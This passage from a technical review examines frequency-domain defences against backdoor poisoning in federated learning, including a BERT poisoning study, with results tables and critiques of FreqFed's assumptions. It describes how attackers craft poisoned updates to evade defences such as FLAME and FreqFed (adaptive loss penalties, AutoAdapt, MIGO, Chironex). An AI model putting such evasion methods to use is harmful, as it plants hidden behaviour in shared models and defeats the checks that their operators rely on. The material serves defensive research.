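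*Frequency Principle* (2019) explicitly distinguishes the frequency of a network's response from the frequency of an image. FreqFed measures neither of these:

| Kind of frequency | What it measures | Work that studies it |
|---|---|---|
| Image frequency | How quickly brightness or colour changes from pixel to pixel | Xu and colleagues |
| Response frequency | How quickly a network's output changes as its input changes | Rahaman and colleagues |
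| Weight frequency | How quickly the weights change from one position in a matrix to the next | Fereidooni and colleagues |

Response frequency and weight frequency can differ completely. Suppose a network has one input and four hidden neurons, with input weights (1, −1, 1, −1). Swapping the second and third neurons, together with all their connections, changes the list to (1, 1, −1, −1). The network still computes the same function, so its response frequencies are unchanged. But as the table of four-number lists showed, 85% of the energy in the weights was in the highest coefficient before the swap, and 85% is in the second lowest after it.

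FreqFed can still meaningfully compare updates because all clients receive the same global model with its neurons in the same order. But what the low frequencies contain depends partly on how the neurons happen to be numbered, and research on learning order can't establish that a backdoor will show up there.

The research on response frequency might even link backdoors to high frequencies rather than low ones. *Frequency Principle* explains that when a function has strong high frequencies, a small change in an image may cause a large change in the output. A backdoor with a small trigger behaves this way, because a few altered pixels are enough to change the label.

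Fereidooni and colleagues also argue more generally that a backdoor leaves extra structure in the weights. This is plausible, but they acknowledge that the structure could be subtle, and their argument doesn't explain why it should appear in the low frequencies. The case for FreqFed therefore depends much more on its experimental results than on its theory.

### Results against backdoors

Fereidooni and colleagues tested FreqFed on nine datasets, covering images, text, network traffic, speech and graphs. They used an "iid rate" to control how similar the clients' data was. At a rate of 0.9, 90% of a client's examples come from all classes and the other 10% from a single class. At a rate of 0, every client has examples of only one class.

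The main image tests used CIFAR-10 with an iid rate of 0.9, so honest clients were fairly similar. In these tests, 30% of clients were malicious and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned. The attacks worked under different constraints:

- **Constrain-and-scale**, from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adds a penalty to training that discourages unusual updates, then scales the result within a limit.
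- **The edge-case attack** is the projected attack on rare inputs by Wang and colleagues.
- **The distributed attack** divides the trigger among several malicious clients.
- **3DFed** adjusts itself from feedback about earlier rounds and adds decoy models to mislead the server.

The table also includes a word-prediction test with *Neurotoxin* and a speaker-recognition test.

| Task and attack | Malicious clients | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FreqFed | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FreqFed |
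|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel trigger | 30% | 100% | 0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 30% | 73.4% | 4.1% | 86.1% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-10, distributed trigger | 30% | 93.8% | 0.4% | 76.4% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 3DFed | 30% | 94.6% | 10.4% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Reddit posts, Neurotoxin | 25% | 100% | 0% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| Speech, constrain-and-scale | 49% | 100% | 0% | 96.1% | 94.9% |

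The attack success rate was 4.2% in the edge-case test and 9.9% in the 3DFed test even without an attack, so non-zero rates under FreqFed don't show that backdoors survived the defence. In the 3DFed test, the attacker wanted every image to be given one label, such as "ship", and about a tenth of the test images belonged to that class.

The intrusion-detection test used traffic from internet-connected household devices. The attackers tried to make the detector miss the traffic that Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices, sends when scanning for new devices to infect. Averaged over 12 types of device, the detector missed 98.5% of the botnet's packets without a defence and none with FreqFed. On graphs that represent proteins and chemical compounds, FreqFed reduced the attack success rate to 0% in all 15 combinations of dataset and network, with 49% of clients malicious. Main-task accuracy fell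 by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Fereidooni and colleagues attribute part of FreqFed's success on speech to the trigger, which lay in the low frequencies of the audio. They suggest that this made the poisoned models stand out in the low frequencies of their weights. This explanation assumes a link between sound waves and positions in a weight matrix, which the experiment didn't test. FreqFed worked equally well on word prediction, where the inputs have no comparable frequencies.

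FreqFed stayed effective on CIFAR-10 even with an iid rate of 0, as long as fewer than half the clients were malicious. If half or more were malicious, the attackers could form the largest group. In a later test in *TrojanDam* (2025), FreqFed initially caught over 90% of the poisoned updates in a distributed attack, but the attack success rate still reached about 40% by round 600.

### Untargeted attacks and the comparison with clipping

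The untargeted tests used 49% malicious clients and an iid rate of 0.7. One group of attackers mislabelled their data, another sent random updates, and a third maximised the model's error while limiting its distance from honest models. FreqFed kept accuracy within one percentage point of its normal level in every case. The following table gives accuracy under the distance-limited attack:

| Dataset | No attack | No defence | Clipping and noise | FLAME | FreqFed |
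|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.3% | 10.0% | 43.0% | 68.7% | 77.1% |
| MNIST | 98.6% | 44.5% | 52.4% | 69.3% | 98.3% |
| EMNIST | 81.4% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 54.1% | 81.3% |

Clipping is at a disadvantage here because it still averages in the poisoned updates, which make up almost half the total. FreqFed excludes them all if it groups the clients correctly. FLAME also filters out suspicious updates, so its lower scores suggest that it either accepted some attackers or rejected useful honest clients.

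FreqFed has almost no advantage over FLAME against backdoors. In a constrain-and-scale attack by 25% of clients, both defences reduced the attack success rate to 0% on Reddit posts, CIFAR-10 and network traffic. FreqFed's main-task accuracy was higher by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4 percentage points respectively. DeepSight and FoolsGold also reduced the attack success rate to 0% on all three datasets in Fereidooni and colleagues' own results, although they call FreqFed the only defence that worked on all three. FoolsGold lost nine percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while DeepSight lost less than three.

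Clipping with noise did worse. It stopped the backdoor on CIFAR-10, but the attack success rate was 17.8% on Reddit posts and 86.6% on network traffic. Accuracy on Reddit posts also fell from 22.6% to 14.7%. It is unclear how much of this comes from the method itself, because results depend heavily on the bound and the amount of noise, as the digit experiments by Sun and colleagues showed. The nine rival defences did not include a plain norm bound.

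The share of attackers is also far higher than a well-guarded phone app is likely to face, so the results are most relevant to platforms that let anyone register.

### Tests against attackers who know the defence

FreqFed's main adaptive test gave the attacker a reason to keep the low frequencies normal. The malicious clients trained their models to minimise

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{ano}}$$

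Here *L*<sub>class</sub> measures errors on both ordinary and trigger inputs, and *L*<sub>ano</sub> is the cosine distance between the low frequencies of the poisoned model and those of a clean one. A smaller α gives more weight to *L*<sub>ano</sub>, and so to making the poisoned model resemble a clean one. The attackers knew the honest clients' models in one version of the test and trained their own clean models for comparison in the other, which is more realistic.

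When 25% of clients were malicious and the server had no defence, the backdoor attack succeeded on 94–100% of trigger inputs. FreqFed reduced this to 0%, even when the attackers knew the honest models.

But Fereidooni and colleagues report results only for α = 0.7, which gives more weight to the backdoor and the main task than to evasion. Krauß, König and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Adversarial Adaption for Stealthy Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, explain why a single fixed value is a weak test. Dividing the formula by α leaves *L*<sub>class</sub> plus a penalty with weight (1 − α)/α. This weight is only 0.43 at α = 0.7 but would be 9 at α = 0.1. Finding a good value takes many trials, and even then a fixed value may not work well.

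The choice of α matters more because the distances between whole models are small. In the earlier example, two honest models differed by a cosine distance of 0.0001. Multiplied by 0.3, that adds 0.00003 to the loss, so training would do little to reduce it. Real distances may be larger, but a test at one weight can't show whether the defence is hard to evade or the attacker barely tried. A more convincing experiment would steadily increase that weight and show that the backdoor stops working before the poisoned models begin to pass the defence.

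In another test, the attackers tried to put the backdoor entirely in the high frequencies, the gap shown in the four-number example. After each pass over the data, they replaced the poisoned model's low-frequency coefficients with those of a clean model, converted the result back into weights and continued training. With 30% malicious clients, the attack success rate under FreqFed was 0%.

Backdoor accuracy was also 0% without a defence. The attackers had failed to make a working backdoor, so the test doesn't show that FreqFed can detect one in the high frequencies. Main-task accuracy provides slightly more evidence of detection. On MNIST, the failed backdoor reduced it from 96.8% to 83.9%, and FreqFed restored it to 96.6%, so FreqFed must have rejected at least some harmful updates. On CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy was about 85% with or without FreqFed.

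Fereidooni and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't plant a backdoor without changing the low frequencies. This would be good evidence for their central idea, especially since the attackers could change about seven-eighths of the coefficients. But the researchers tried only one way of confining the backdoor to the other frequencies, and each replacement could undo much of the previous training. An attacker who kept to this restriction at every training step might do better, just as projecting a model during training can preserve a backdoor that later clipping would weaken.

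Their explanation for why FreqFed would still detect such models is also doubtful. They say that converting coefficients back into weights relies on approximations, which leave "significant differences" in the low frequencies. But the DCT is exactly reversible apart from rounding errors, which are normally tiny. Any large differences more likely came from the training that followed each replacement.

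Another experiment tested FreqFed against triggers hidden in the frequencies of the training images. FreqFed reduced the attack success rate from more than 95% to 0% in most settings, as the share of poisoned data varied from 10% to 100%. However, the attackers did not try to disguise the frequencies of their weights, so this was another ordinary backdoor test.

In the most relevant test of the grouping step, all the malicious clients sent identical or nearly identical models to try to form the largest group. Each honest client had images of only one class, which should have made them more likely to split up. Without a defence, the attack success rate rose from 60.6% with 10% malicious clients to 100% with 30% or more. FreqFed kept it at 0% even with 49% malicious clients, whether training started from a random or a pre-trained model. The honest clients evidently stayed together. Fereidooni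 and colleagues suggest this was because they were all working towards the same objective, while the attackers were adding new behaviour.

Krauß and colleagues' AutoAdapt method should provide a stronger test than a fixed α. The attacker specifies a range of normal values for each quantity the server might check, and AutoAdapt adjusts the penalties during training to bring the poisoned model into those ranges. Krauß and colleagues report that it got past a selection of defences and made testing them 15 times faster.

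Fereidooni and colleagues also tested AutoAdapt against FreqFed. They report a 0% attack success rate with 10–49% malicious clients, whether or not the attackers knew about the defence. But they describe the experiment in one paragraph and don't name the dataset or give the success rate without a defence. As the high-frequency test showed, a 0% success rate is hard to interpret without that comparison.

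## Which frequencies carry the poison: rival claims and the filters built on them

FreqFed can work only if poison shows up in the low frequencies of a model's weights. Other researchers expect to find it in the middle or high frequencies. These claims seem to conflict partly because the researchers measured different things and called them all "frequency".

### One backdoor, three kinds of frequency

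Suppose an attacker adds a faint tint to some photographs and trains a model to label every tinted photograph "bird". The tint hardly varies from pixel to pixel, so its image frequency is low.

The response frequency depends on which inputs one compares. It is as low as possible among tinted photographs, because they all get the same label, but high between a photograph and its tinted copy, because the output changes abruptly from one to the other.

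Neither fact determines the weight frequency. Evidence about one kind of frequency applies to another only if an argument connects them. In some networks, for example, each first-layer neuron has one weight per pixel. For a single training image, the gradient for such a neuron's weights is the image multiplied by a number, so a smooth image gives an equally smooth gradient. This argument doesn't apply to later layers, whose inputs come from neurons in an arbitrary order, or to convolutional networks, whose first layer contains only small filters.

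### Backdoors as low-frequency functions

The most direct evidence that backdoors tend towards low frequencies comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Some of the training reviews contained a trigger, either meaningless letter pairs or a fixed sentence, and carried the attacker's chosen label. They then used Fourier analysis to split the model's output into low- and high-frequency parts, separately for clean and triggered reviews.

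On clean reviews, the high-frequency share of the model's output grew during training. On triggered reviews, that share was typically about a hundred times smaller, and almost all of the output was low-frequency. The model also learned the backdoor faster than the ordinary task, which fits the finding that networks learn low-frequency functions first.

Wu and colleagues note that they measured response frequency, not the frequency of the input. Their result also follows largely from the design of the attack. Every triggered review gets the same label, so the model has to learn only a constant function on those reviews, and a constant has no high frequencies. The abrupt change between a clean review and its triggered copy doesn't appear in the results because they analysed clean and triggered reviews separately. A backdoor whose output varied with the input might not look low-frequency.

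The finding is still useful to someone who controls the training. Wu and colleagues built a defence, MuScleLoRA, that rescales frequencies so that the model learns the ordinary task sooner. It reduced the average attack success rate to below 15% on several datasets, but it also restricts training to low-rank adapters and guides it with a few dozen clean examples, so the rescaling may not account for the whole reduction. A federated server doesn't control its clients' training. It has to find poison in the weights, and this experiment gives no evidence about where to look.

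### Finding poisoned examples by their gradients

*ProtegoFed* takes the low-frequency claim from this earlier work and extends it to gradients. It argues that gradients determine how the weights change, so examples that teach a backdoor should have gradients with a distinctive spectrum. The setting also differs from FreqFed's. All the clients are honest, but outside users have slipped poisoned examples into their data, so the system looks for bad examples instead of bad clients. It does this once, before training starts:

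1. Each client computes a separate gradient for every training example, using a single small matrix in the last layer's adapter. It applies the two-dimensional DCT to each gradient.
2. The client compresses each spectrum to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar vectors close together, and clusters the resulting points.
3. It sends the server the average spectrum of its largest cluster, which it presumes to be clean.
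4. The server clusters these averages and takes the centre of the largest group as a global reference.
5. Each client adds the reference to its own examples as an extra point and clusters again. It trains only on the examples that end up in the same cluster as the reference.

The reference helps clients whose own data is mostly poisoned. In one test, 60% of clients had data that was 70% poisoned. One attacker had poisoned half of these clients, and another, using a different trigger, had poisoned the rest. The clients found 11% of the poisoned examples without the reference and 99% with it, presumably because the two attackers' examples formed separate groups, leaving the clean group as the largest. The method fails when poisoned data dominates on every client.

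The main test had 25 clients, each with 10% poisoned data, and covered four attacks on four question-answering datasets. *ProtegoFed* found every poisoned example in 14 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset, and at least 92% of them in the other two. The attack success rate was zero in all 16. Judging from the detection scores, about a quarter of the examples it removed in the worst case were clean. The attacks were existing ways of poisoning text, and none was designed to make the gradients of poisoned examples look normal.

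FreqFed did badly in the same test, with an attack success rate above 90% in 13 of the 16 combinations. It compares whole clients, so it has no clean group to choose when every client holds some poisoned data. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, however, it kept the attack success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half the clients held poisoned data.

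ProtegoFed's success is good evidence that gradients can reveal poisoned examples, but weak evidence about which frequencies carry the poison. The DCT alone doesn't change the distances between gradients, and ProtegoFed keeps every coefficient, so clustering the raw gradients should give the same groups, apart from some randomness in UMAP. Huang and Yang (2026) make a similar objection to FreqFed in *TASER*, but it applies only partly, because FreqFed drops the high frequencies before it measures distances.

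*ProtegoFed* tested several of the adapters' thin matrices, labelled A and B, on one dataset, and the choice of weights mattered a great deal. The last column below is derived from the published scores.

| Matrix used for the gradients | Poisoned examples found | Share of removed examples that were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| B, last layer | 100% | 100% |
| B, middle layer | 82% | 45% |
| B, first layer | 28% | 10% |
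| A, last layer | 37% | 8% |

Since 10% of all the examples were poisoned, the results in the last two rows are no better than removing examples at random would give. *ProtegoFed* suggests that A does badly because its random starting values distort the clustering. A simpler explanation is that the gradient for A contains B as a factor and B starts at zero, so before training the gradient for A is exactly zero for every example.

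The system also relies on clients to run the check honestly. *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in split learning, a related method in which clients train one after another and keep only the model's first and last layers. Each client receives several recent versions of these layers and adds its own. It then scores each version for signs of poisoning in the frequencies of its weights, removes the most suspicious one and passes on the rest. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the client followed this procedure.

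Sheybani and colleagues report attack success rates below 6%, with less than ten seconds of extra work for a client whose model has a million parameters. The proof prevents a client from skipping the check, but a poisoned model whose spectrum looks ordinary can still pass it.

### TASER and the middle frequencies

The argument that poison appears in high frequencies is mostly intuitive. If honest updates vary smoothly, an attacker's interference should look like an abrupt change. Huang and Yang rely partly on this idea when they write that adversarial changes are more likely to appear in "mid-to-high frequency bands". They also claim, more specifically, that stealthy attacks concentrate in the middle frequencies.

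Huang and Yang recorded which frequencies had the most energy in the updates of 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds. The differences between the two groups were scattered across the spectrum with a traditional backdoor attack, but concentrated with a stealthy one, particularly in the middle frequencies. They explain that a stealthy attacker imitates honest updates at low frequencies and avoids suspicious disturbances at high ones, which leaves the middle frequencies for the backdoor.

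The explanation has a gap, because evading defences such as Krum and FLAME gives an attacker no particular reason to avoid high frequencies. These defences measure distances or angles between whole updates, which give equal weight to a change of a given size at any frequency. In PFedBA, the stealthy attack in the comparison, the attacker chooses the trigger so that the backdoor's gradient points in nearly the same direction as the main task's, and doesn't control individual frequencies. The pattern may be real, but it could be specific to that attack or to the order in which the researchers listed the weights.

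TASER is a filter for swarms of drones that train a model together without a central server. Each drone exchanges updates only with its neighbours, over a slow radio link, so sending fewer numbers is useful in itself. In each round, a drone does the following:

1. It computes gradients on several small batches of its own clean data and applies the DCT to each.
2. It gives every frequency a score, which is high if the coefficient has a lot of energy and keeps the same sign from batch to batch.
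3. It keeps the top *k* per cent of frequencies and tells its neighbours which ones they are.
4. The neighbours send back only those coefficients from their own updates.
5. The drone combines the coefficients, converts the result back into weights with the inverse DCT, and updates its model.

If $\hat g_b[j]$ is coefficient *j* of the gradient on batch *b*, the score is

$$\text{score}[j] = \alpha \sum_b \hat g_b[j]^2 + (1-\alpha)\left|\sum_b \hat g_b[j]\right|$$

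Suppose there are two batches and α = 0.5. A coefficient with values 3 and 3 has an energy of 18 and a consistency of 6, so it scores 12. One with values 3 and −3 has the same energy but a consistency of 0, so it scores 9.

The balance between the two terms depends on the size of the gradients, because only one of them contains squares. If all these values were 100 times smaller, the consistent coefficient would score about 34 times as much as the other, instead of a third more. The filter could therefore select different frequencies as gradients shrink during training, even if their relative sizes stay the same.

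TASER keeps the frequencies that matter most on clean data and removes the rest, whether or not they fall in the middle band. Only poison in the retained frequencies reaches the drone.

Huang and Yang tested this with 200 clients, of which 20% were malicious and had poisoned 30% of their data. Ten clients took part in each of 100 rounds. The results on CIFAR-10 under PFedBA depended on how much of the spectrum TASER kept:

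| Frequencies kept | Backdoor | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Survived to a moderate extent | Less affected than at 10% |
| 10% | Attack success rate of about 15% | Accuracy within 5% of the baseline |
| 5% | Weaker still | Accuracy fell severely |

They recommend keeping 10–20%. (The paper describes one of its two limits on *k* as a minimum needed for security, but its formula takes the smaller of the two, which makes that limit a maximum.)

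Huang and Yang attribute the backdoor's survival at 30% to the middle frequencies the filter still lets through. But keeping more of an update preserves more of everything in it, including the backdoor. A fairer test of their explanation would delete only the middle band, or compare TASER with a filter that keeps the largest 10% of the raw entries without using the DCT.

The other attack in the tests was Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack, which targets rare inputs. TASER kept the success rate of both attacks below 20% on CIFAR-10 and on handwritten characters. FreqFed also did fairly well, but the backdoor became much stronger whenever FreqFed selected a group containing many attackers.

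Neither attack was designed to evade TASER. An attacker who knew about the filter would try to put the backdoor in the frequencies it keeps. These are easy to learn because the protocol has each drone announce them before its neighbours reply.

### Fourier transforms across clients

Some defences use a Fourier transform but do not depend on whether the poison is in high or low frequencies. For each weight, *FedRDF* (Mármol Campos, Gonzalez-Vidal and colleagues, 2024) takes the values that all the clients sent and aims to find the one around which most clients cluster, to use in the global model. "Frequency" here means how common a value is, so the method can't show where in an update the poison lies.

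Their published formula doesn't seem to do this. It sorts the clients' values, applies the Fourier transform to the sorted list, and returns the value at the position where the transform is largest. Suppose three honest clients send 10 and one attacker sends −5. The sorted list is (−5, 10, 10, 10), and its Fourier coefficients have sizes 25, 15, 15 and 15. The first is the largest, so the rule returns the first value, the attacker's −5. The software they tested may include a step the formula leaves out, such as counting how many values fall in each interval.

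The Fourier rule did well in experiments on handwritten characters with 100 clients. When half the clients sent random weights, its accuracy was 82%, compared with 79% for the median and 41% for plain averaging. In a harder test, attackers colluded to push the shared model as far as they could, while keeping the models they sent no further from their own normally trained models than those were from one another. The rule's accuracy was still 81% when nearly half the clients were malicious.

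Without attackers, the Fourier rule scored about two percentage points lower than averaging, so Mármol Campos and colleagues use it only when they detect an attack. To detect one, they check whether the values from a sample of clients follow the same distribution as the values from the rest. If the sample is random, though, both groups should contain a similar share of malicious clients, so their distributions should look alike whether or not there is an attack.

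*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025), a later system by the same team, adds a filter before the Fourier rule. It divides the range of weight values into 45 bands and replaces each weight with a symbol for its band. This ignores small differences between clients and exaggerates those that cross a boundary. The server compares the clients' strings of symbols and clusters them. If it finds more than one cluster, it splits the clients into two groups and discards the smaller.

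When 10–40% of the 50 clients were malicious, the filter classified every client correctly in three of six attacks. When there were no attackers, it wrongly rejected about 20% of clients.

The Fourier rule helped mainly when the filter made mistakes. In a "mimic" attack, all the malicious clients copy the update of one unusual honest client, so each copy has a genuine length and spectrum. With 40% of clients malicious, accuracy under this attack was 82% with the Fourier rule and 59% with plain averaging after the same filter. Under the other five attacks, averaging did slightly better.

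Both systems were tested only against untargeted attacks by attackers who did not know the aggregation rule. Mármol Campos and colleagues measured how well *FLAegis* detected malicious clients and how accurate the model remained, but neither measurement shows whether a backdoor would get past the defence.

### Triggers hidden in image frequencies

Several attacks also work "in the frequency domain", but they change the frequencies of images, not of updates. They do this to hide the trigger from people, because a slight change spread over a whole photograph is harder to spot than a small coloured square in the corner.

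In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) alter an image's lowest frequencies, including the one that represents its average brightness. They tested the attack on personalised federated learning, in which clients share most of a model but adapt parts of it to their own data. Ten of 100 clients were malicious. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on traffic signs, compared with 95% on both for a simple visible trigger. The invisible trigger therefore gave little or no advantage in planting the backdoor.

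The type of trigger mattered more for removing the backdoor afterwards. On one network, I-BAU, a defence that retrains a finished model to forget its backdoors, reduced the visible trigger's success rate from 98% to 59%, but DCInject's only from 98% to 90%. On another network, the visible trigger's success rate fell to 10%, while the two versions of DCInject still succeeded 66% and 89% of the time. Birhan and colleagues also tried to remove the trigger by reconstructing the images, but the attack still succeeded 85% of the time.

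These defences examine models or images, not clients' updates. Birhan and colleagues constrain how the poisoned images look, but their malicious clients otherwise train normally on poisoned data. Their results therefore don't show whether a norm bound or FreqFed would stop the attack. In tests by Fereidooni and colleagues, FreqFed stopped most backdoors with frequency-based triggers, which suggests that an invisible trigger doesn't by itself make the update hard to detect.

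*Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Chironex, an attack that hides its trigger and its model update in separate ways. It hides the trigger by blending part of another picture's DCT spectrum into each poisoned image. To hide the update, it adds two penalties to the malicious client's training. One discourages reliance on the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor, and the other keeps the poisoned model close, in Euclidean distance, to a clean model that the attacker trains for comparison.

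On FashionMNIST, with FLAME as the defence and 1% of the 1,000 clients malicious, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of trigger inputs, and main-task accuracy was 90.7%. FLAME accepted about 80% of the malicious updates and rejected about 40% of the honest ones.

Qiao and colleagues then switched off the penalties one at a time. Without the penalty on neurons, the attack success rate fell to about 20%. Without the penalty on distance, it fell to zero, although the trigger was just as hard to see. They suggest that a less visible trigger also makes malicious updates more similar to honest ones, but any such effect was too weak to get the backdoor past FLAME.

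## When frequency filtering fails

FreqFed assumes that poison is easier to detect in a model's frequencies than in its weights. There are two mathematical objections to this assumption, one about how much the discrete cosine transform (DCT) can reveal and the other about what "frequency" means when the weights have no natural order.

### What the transform adds

Write the DCT as a matrix *C*, so that an update *x* has coefficients *Cx*. In the orthonormal form, the rows of *C* have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so *C*<sup>T</sup>*C* is the identity matrix. For any two updates,

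$$(Cx)\cdot(Cy) = x^{T} C^{T} C\, y = x \cdot y$$

The DCT preserves inner products, so it also preserves lengths and angles, which depend only on them. Rotating a map similarly changes every town's coordinates but not the distances between towns. A server that clustered clients by all their coefficients would therefore find the same groups as one that clustered the raw weights.

Huang and Yang conclude that FreqFed offers "no significant improvement over FLAME", which clusters updates directly. But FreqFed drops about seven-eighths of the coefficients before it measures any distances. If *L* stands for the low frequencies and *H* for the high ones, the product of two updates splits into two parts:

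$$x \cdot y = X_L \cdot Y_L + X_H \cdot Y_H$$

FreqFed uses only the low-frequency part, which can greatly change the distances between updates. Suppose each update has one low-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient, in that order. Two honest clients send (1, 3) and (1, −3), and an attacker sends (−1, 3). With both coefficients, the cosine distance between the honest updates is 1.8, while the attacker's update is only 0.2 from the first honest one. Without the high-frequency coefficient, the honest updates are at distance 0 from each other and the attacker's is at distance 2 from both.

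The four-number example in the account of FreqFed had the opposite result because the poison was in the high frequencies, and dropping them hid it. The filter helps if honest clients differ mainly in the high frequencies and the poison is in the low ones. We can't tell from algebra whether real updates meet these conditions.

Fereidooni and colleagues found no difference between FreqFed and FLAME against backdoors, but a large one against untargeted attacks. When 49% of clients mislabelled their data, accuracy on MNIST digits was 97.8% under FreqFed and 64.1% under FLAME, and on CIFAR-10 photographs it was 77.1% and 65.4%. These measurements don't support the claim that the two defences perform equally well, and Huang and Yang didn't include FLAME in their own experiments.

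*TrojanDam* independently compared both defences against backdoors on CIFAR-10. It tested 26 combinations of image network (ResNet18 or ResNet34), backdoor and training method. FreqFed had the lower attack success rate in 20 of them, although it often failed too.

Neither comparison shows that low frequencies made the difference, because FLAME also clips updates and adds noise. A better control would replace the DCT with a random projection. The server would reduce each client's weights to *m* weighted sums, where *m* is the number of coefficients FreqFed keeps, using the same random multipliers for every client. This favours no frequency band, and the relative error in squared distances is typically only about √(2/*m*). That would be about 4% for a 100 × 100 matrix, where FreqFed keeps 1,326 coefficients, and about 0.4% for a million weights.

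Clustering after a random projection should therefore give nearly the same groups as clustering the raw weights. If FreqFed did better than this control, the low frequencies would contain something useful, but if it only matched the control, its DCT would be little more than a way to compress the weights. Fereidooni and colleagues don't report this test, or one that keeps an equal number of high-frequency coefficients instead.

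### Neurons have no natural order

The DCT depends on the order of its inputs, but a network's output doesn't depend on how its neurons are numbered, as the earlier example of swapping two neurons showed. A layer with 512 neurons has 512! (more than 10^1000) equivalent orderings.

In the table of four-number lists, (1, 1, −1, −1) has about 85% of its energy in the second-lowest coefficient, and reordering it as (1, −1, 1, −1) puts about 85% in the highest. To see how this could affect a defence, suppose an honest client changes four weights, one for each of four neurons, by (1, 1, 1, 1). An attacker makes the same change but adds (1, 1, −1, −1) as poison. The server compares the two clients' updates using only the two lowest of the four coefficients.

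| Attacker's update | Distance from the honest update, all coefficients | Distance, two lowest coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0) | 0.29 | 0.07 |

Both rows describe the same attack on the same network, except that the second and third neurons have swapped places. The honest update is the same in both rows. Renumbering the neurons doesn't change the distance a server measures between raw weights, but it reduces the filtered distance by three-quarters.

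Averaged over all possible orderings, not just these two, the poison's energy divides equally among the three coefficients above the lowest. The same equal division holds for a list of any length that adds up to zero. Networks normally start from random weights that favour no particular ordering, so poison in a fully connected hidden layer should not concentrate in the low frequencies. The lowest eighth of the coefficients should contain roughly an eighth of its energy.

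By this argument, FreqFed acts much like a random projection in such layers. It should work about as well as clustering the raw weights, which may work quite well, but the low frequencies would be no more useful than any others.

The weights within a convolution kernel have a natural order, because they correspond to neighbouring pixels. But each kernel is small. A layer that connects 256 channels to 256 others contains 65,536 kernels, and the order of the channels is as arbitrary as that of neurons. The DCT can use the order within a kernel only if the server keeps each kernel's weights together when it arranges the layer into a matrix.

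The shared starting model gives every client's neurons the same numbering, so the server can compare coefficients between clients, but this numbering doesn't determine which frequencies contain the poison.

A server could test this by shuffling the neurons of every client's model in the same random way before applying the DCT. If FreqFed detected attacks just as well afterwards, its success would not depend on frequency. Fereidooni and colleagues don't report this test.

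### Five attacks against norm clipping and FreqFed

Neves (2025), in *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning*, tested norm clipping and FreqFed against the same five backdoor attacks. The experiments used CIFAR-10 and 1,000 clients. The server picked ten clients per round, always including three attackers. The attack lasted 300 rounds, followed by 700 rounds with only honest clients. The norm-clipping bound was 0.4.

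None of the three backdoors needed a visible trigger:

- **Common inputs:** the model labels dogs as trucks, although honest clients have correctly labelled dogs.
- **Rare inputs:** the model labels Southwest Airlines planes as trucks.
- **Unseen inputs:** the model labels dogs as cats, and honest clients have no pictures of dogs.

The attacks constrained their updates differently. Projected training keeps the poisoned model within a set distance of the global model. Model replacement doesn't limit the update's length, and here each attacker boosted its update threefold. Neurotoxin avoids the parameters that honest clients change most. 3DFed keeps poisoned models close to the global model in distance and angle, but adds noise so that they don't resemble one another.

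The fifth attack, MIGO, is Neves's own. It keeps each poisoned update within the norm bound or, against defences that compare clients, close to the estimated size of an honest update. Most of the attacker's training examples have correct labels, which also makes the update more like an honest one.

The table gives the highest attack success rate during the experiment and the rate 600 rounds after the attack ended.

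| Backdoor and attack | Norm clipping: highest | Norm clipping: 600 rounds later | FreqFed: highest | FreqFed: 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, projected training | 93.6% | 0% | 95.4% | 29.8% |
| Common, model replacement | 91.8% | 0% | 89.4% | 15.8% |
| Common, Neurotoxin | 97.6% | 12.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Common, 3DFed | 55.6% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Common, MIGO | 97.2% | 47.0% | 90.4% | 13.3% |
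| Rare, projected training | 99.5% | 45.1% | 99.5% | 32.1% |
| Rare, model replacement | 100% | 30.5% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Rare, Neurotoxin | 100% | 75.5% | 100% | 88.1% |
| Rare, 3DFed | 89.3% | 55.4% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare, MIGO | 100% | 94.3% | 99.5% | 86.0% |
| Unseen, projected training | 95.1% | 83.8% | 96.1% | 81.5% |
| Unseen, model replacement | 98.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% | 64.8% |
| Unseen, Neurotoxin | 98.8% | 77.5% | 80.5% | 65.4% |
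| Unseen, 3DFed | 88.7% | 74.5% | 76.0% | 66.2% |
| Unseen, MIGO | 99.2% | 86.2% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

In the test on unseen inputs, FreqFed rejected all of Neurotoxin's updates, yet the attack success rate peaked at 80.5% and later settled at about 65%. Much of that rate has nothing to do with the attack, because a model that has never seen a dog often labels it as a cat even without an attack.

Allowing for this, FreqFed stopped six of the 15 combinations: 3DFed on all three backdoors, Neurotoxin on common and unseen inputs, and model replacement on rare inputs. Norm clipping didn't prevent any of the backdoors while the attack lasted, though several on common inputs disappeared afterwards.

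FreqFed failed more abruptly. During the model replacement attack, it rejected every poisoned update in 299 of 300 rounds. In the remaining round, it accepted all three poisoned updates and rejected every honest one. That single round was enough to plant the backdoors on common and unseen inputs. The backdoor on common inputs still worked 65.5% of the time 100 rounds after the attack ended, whereas under norm clipping it had disappeared by then.

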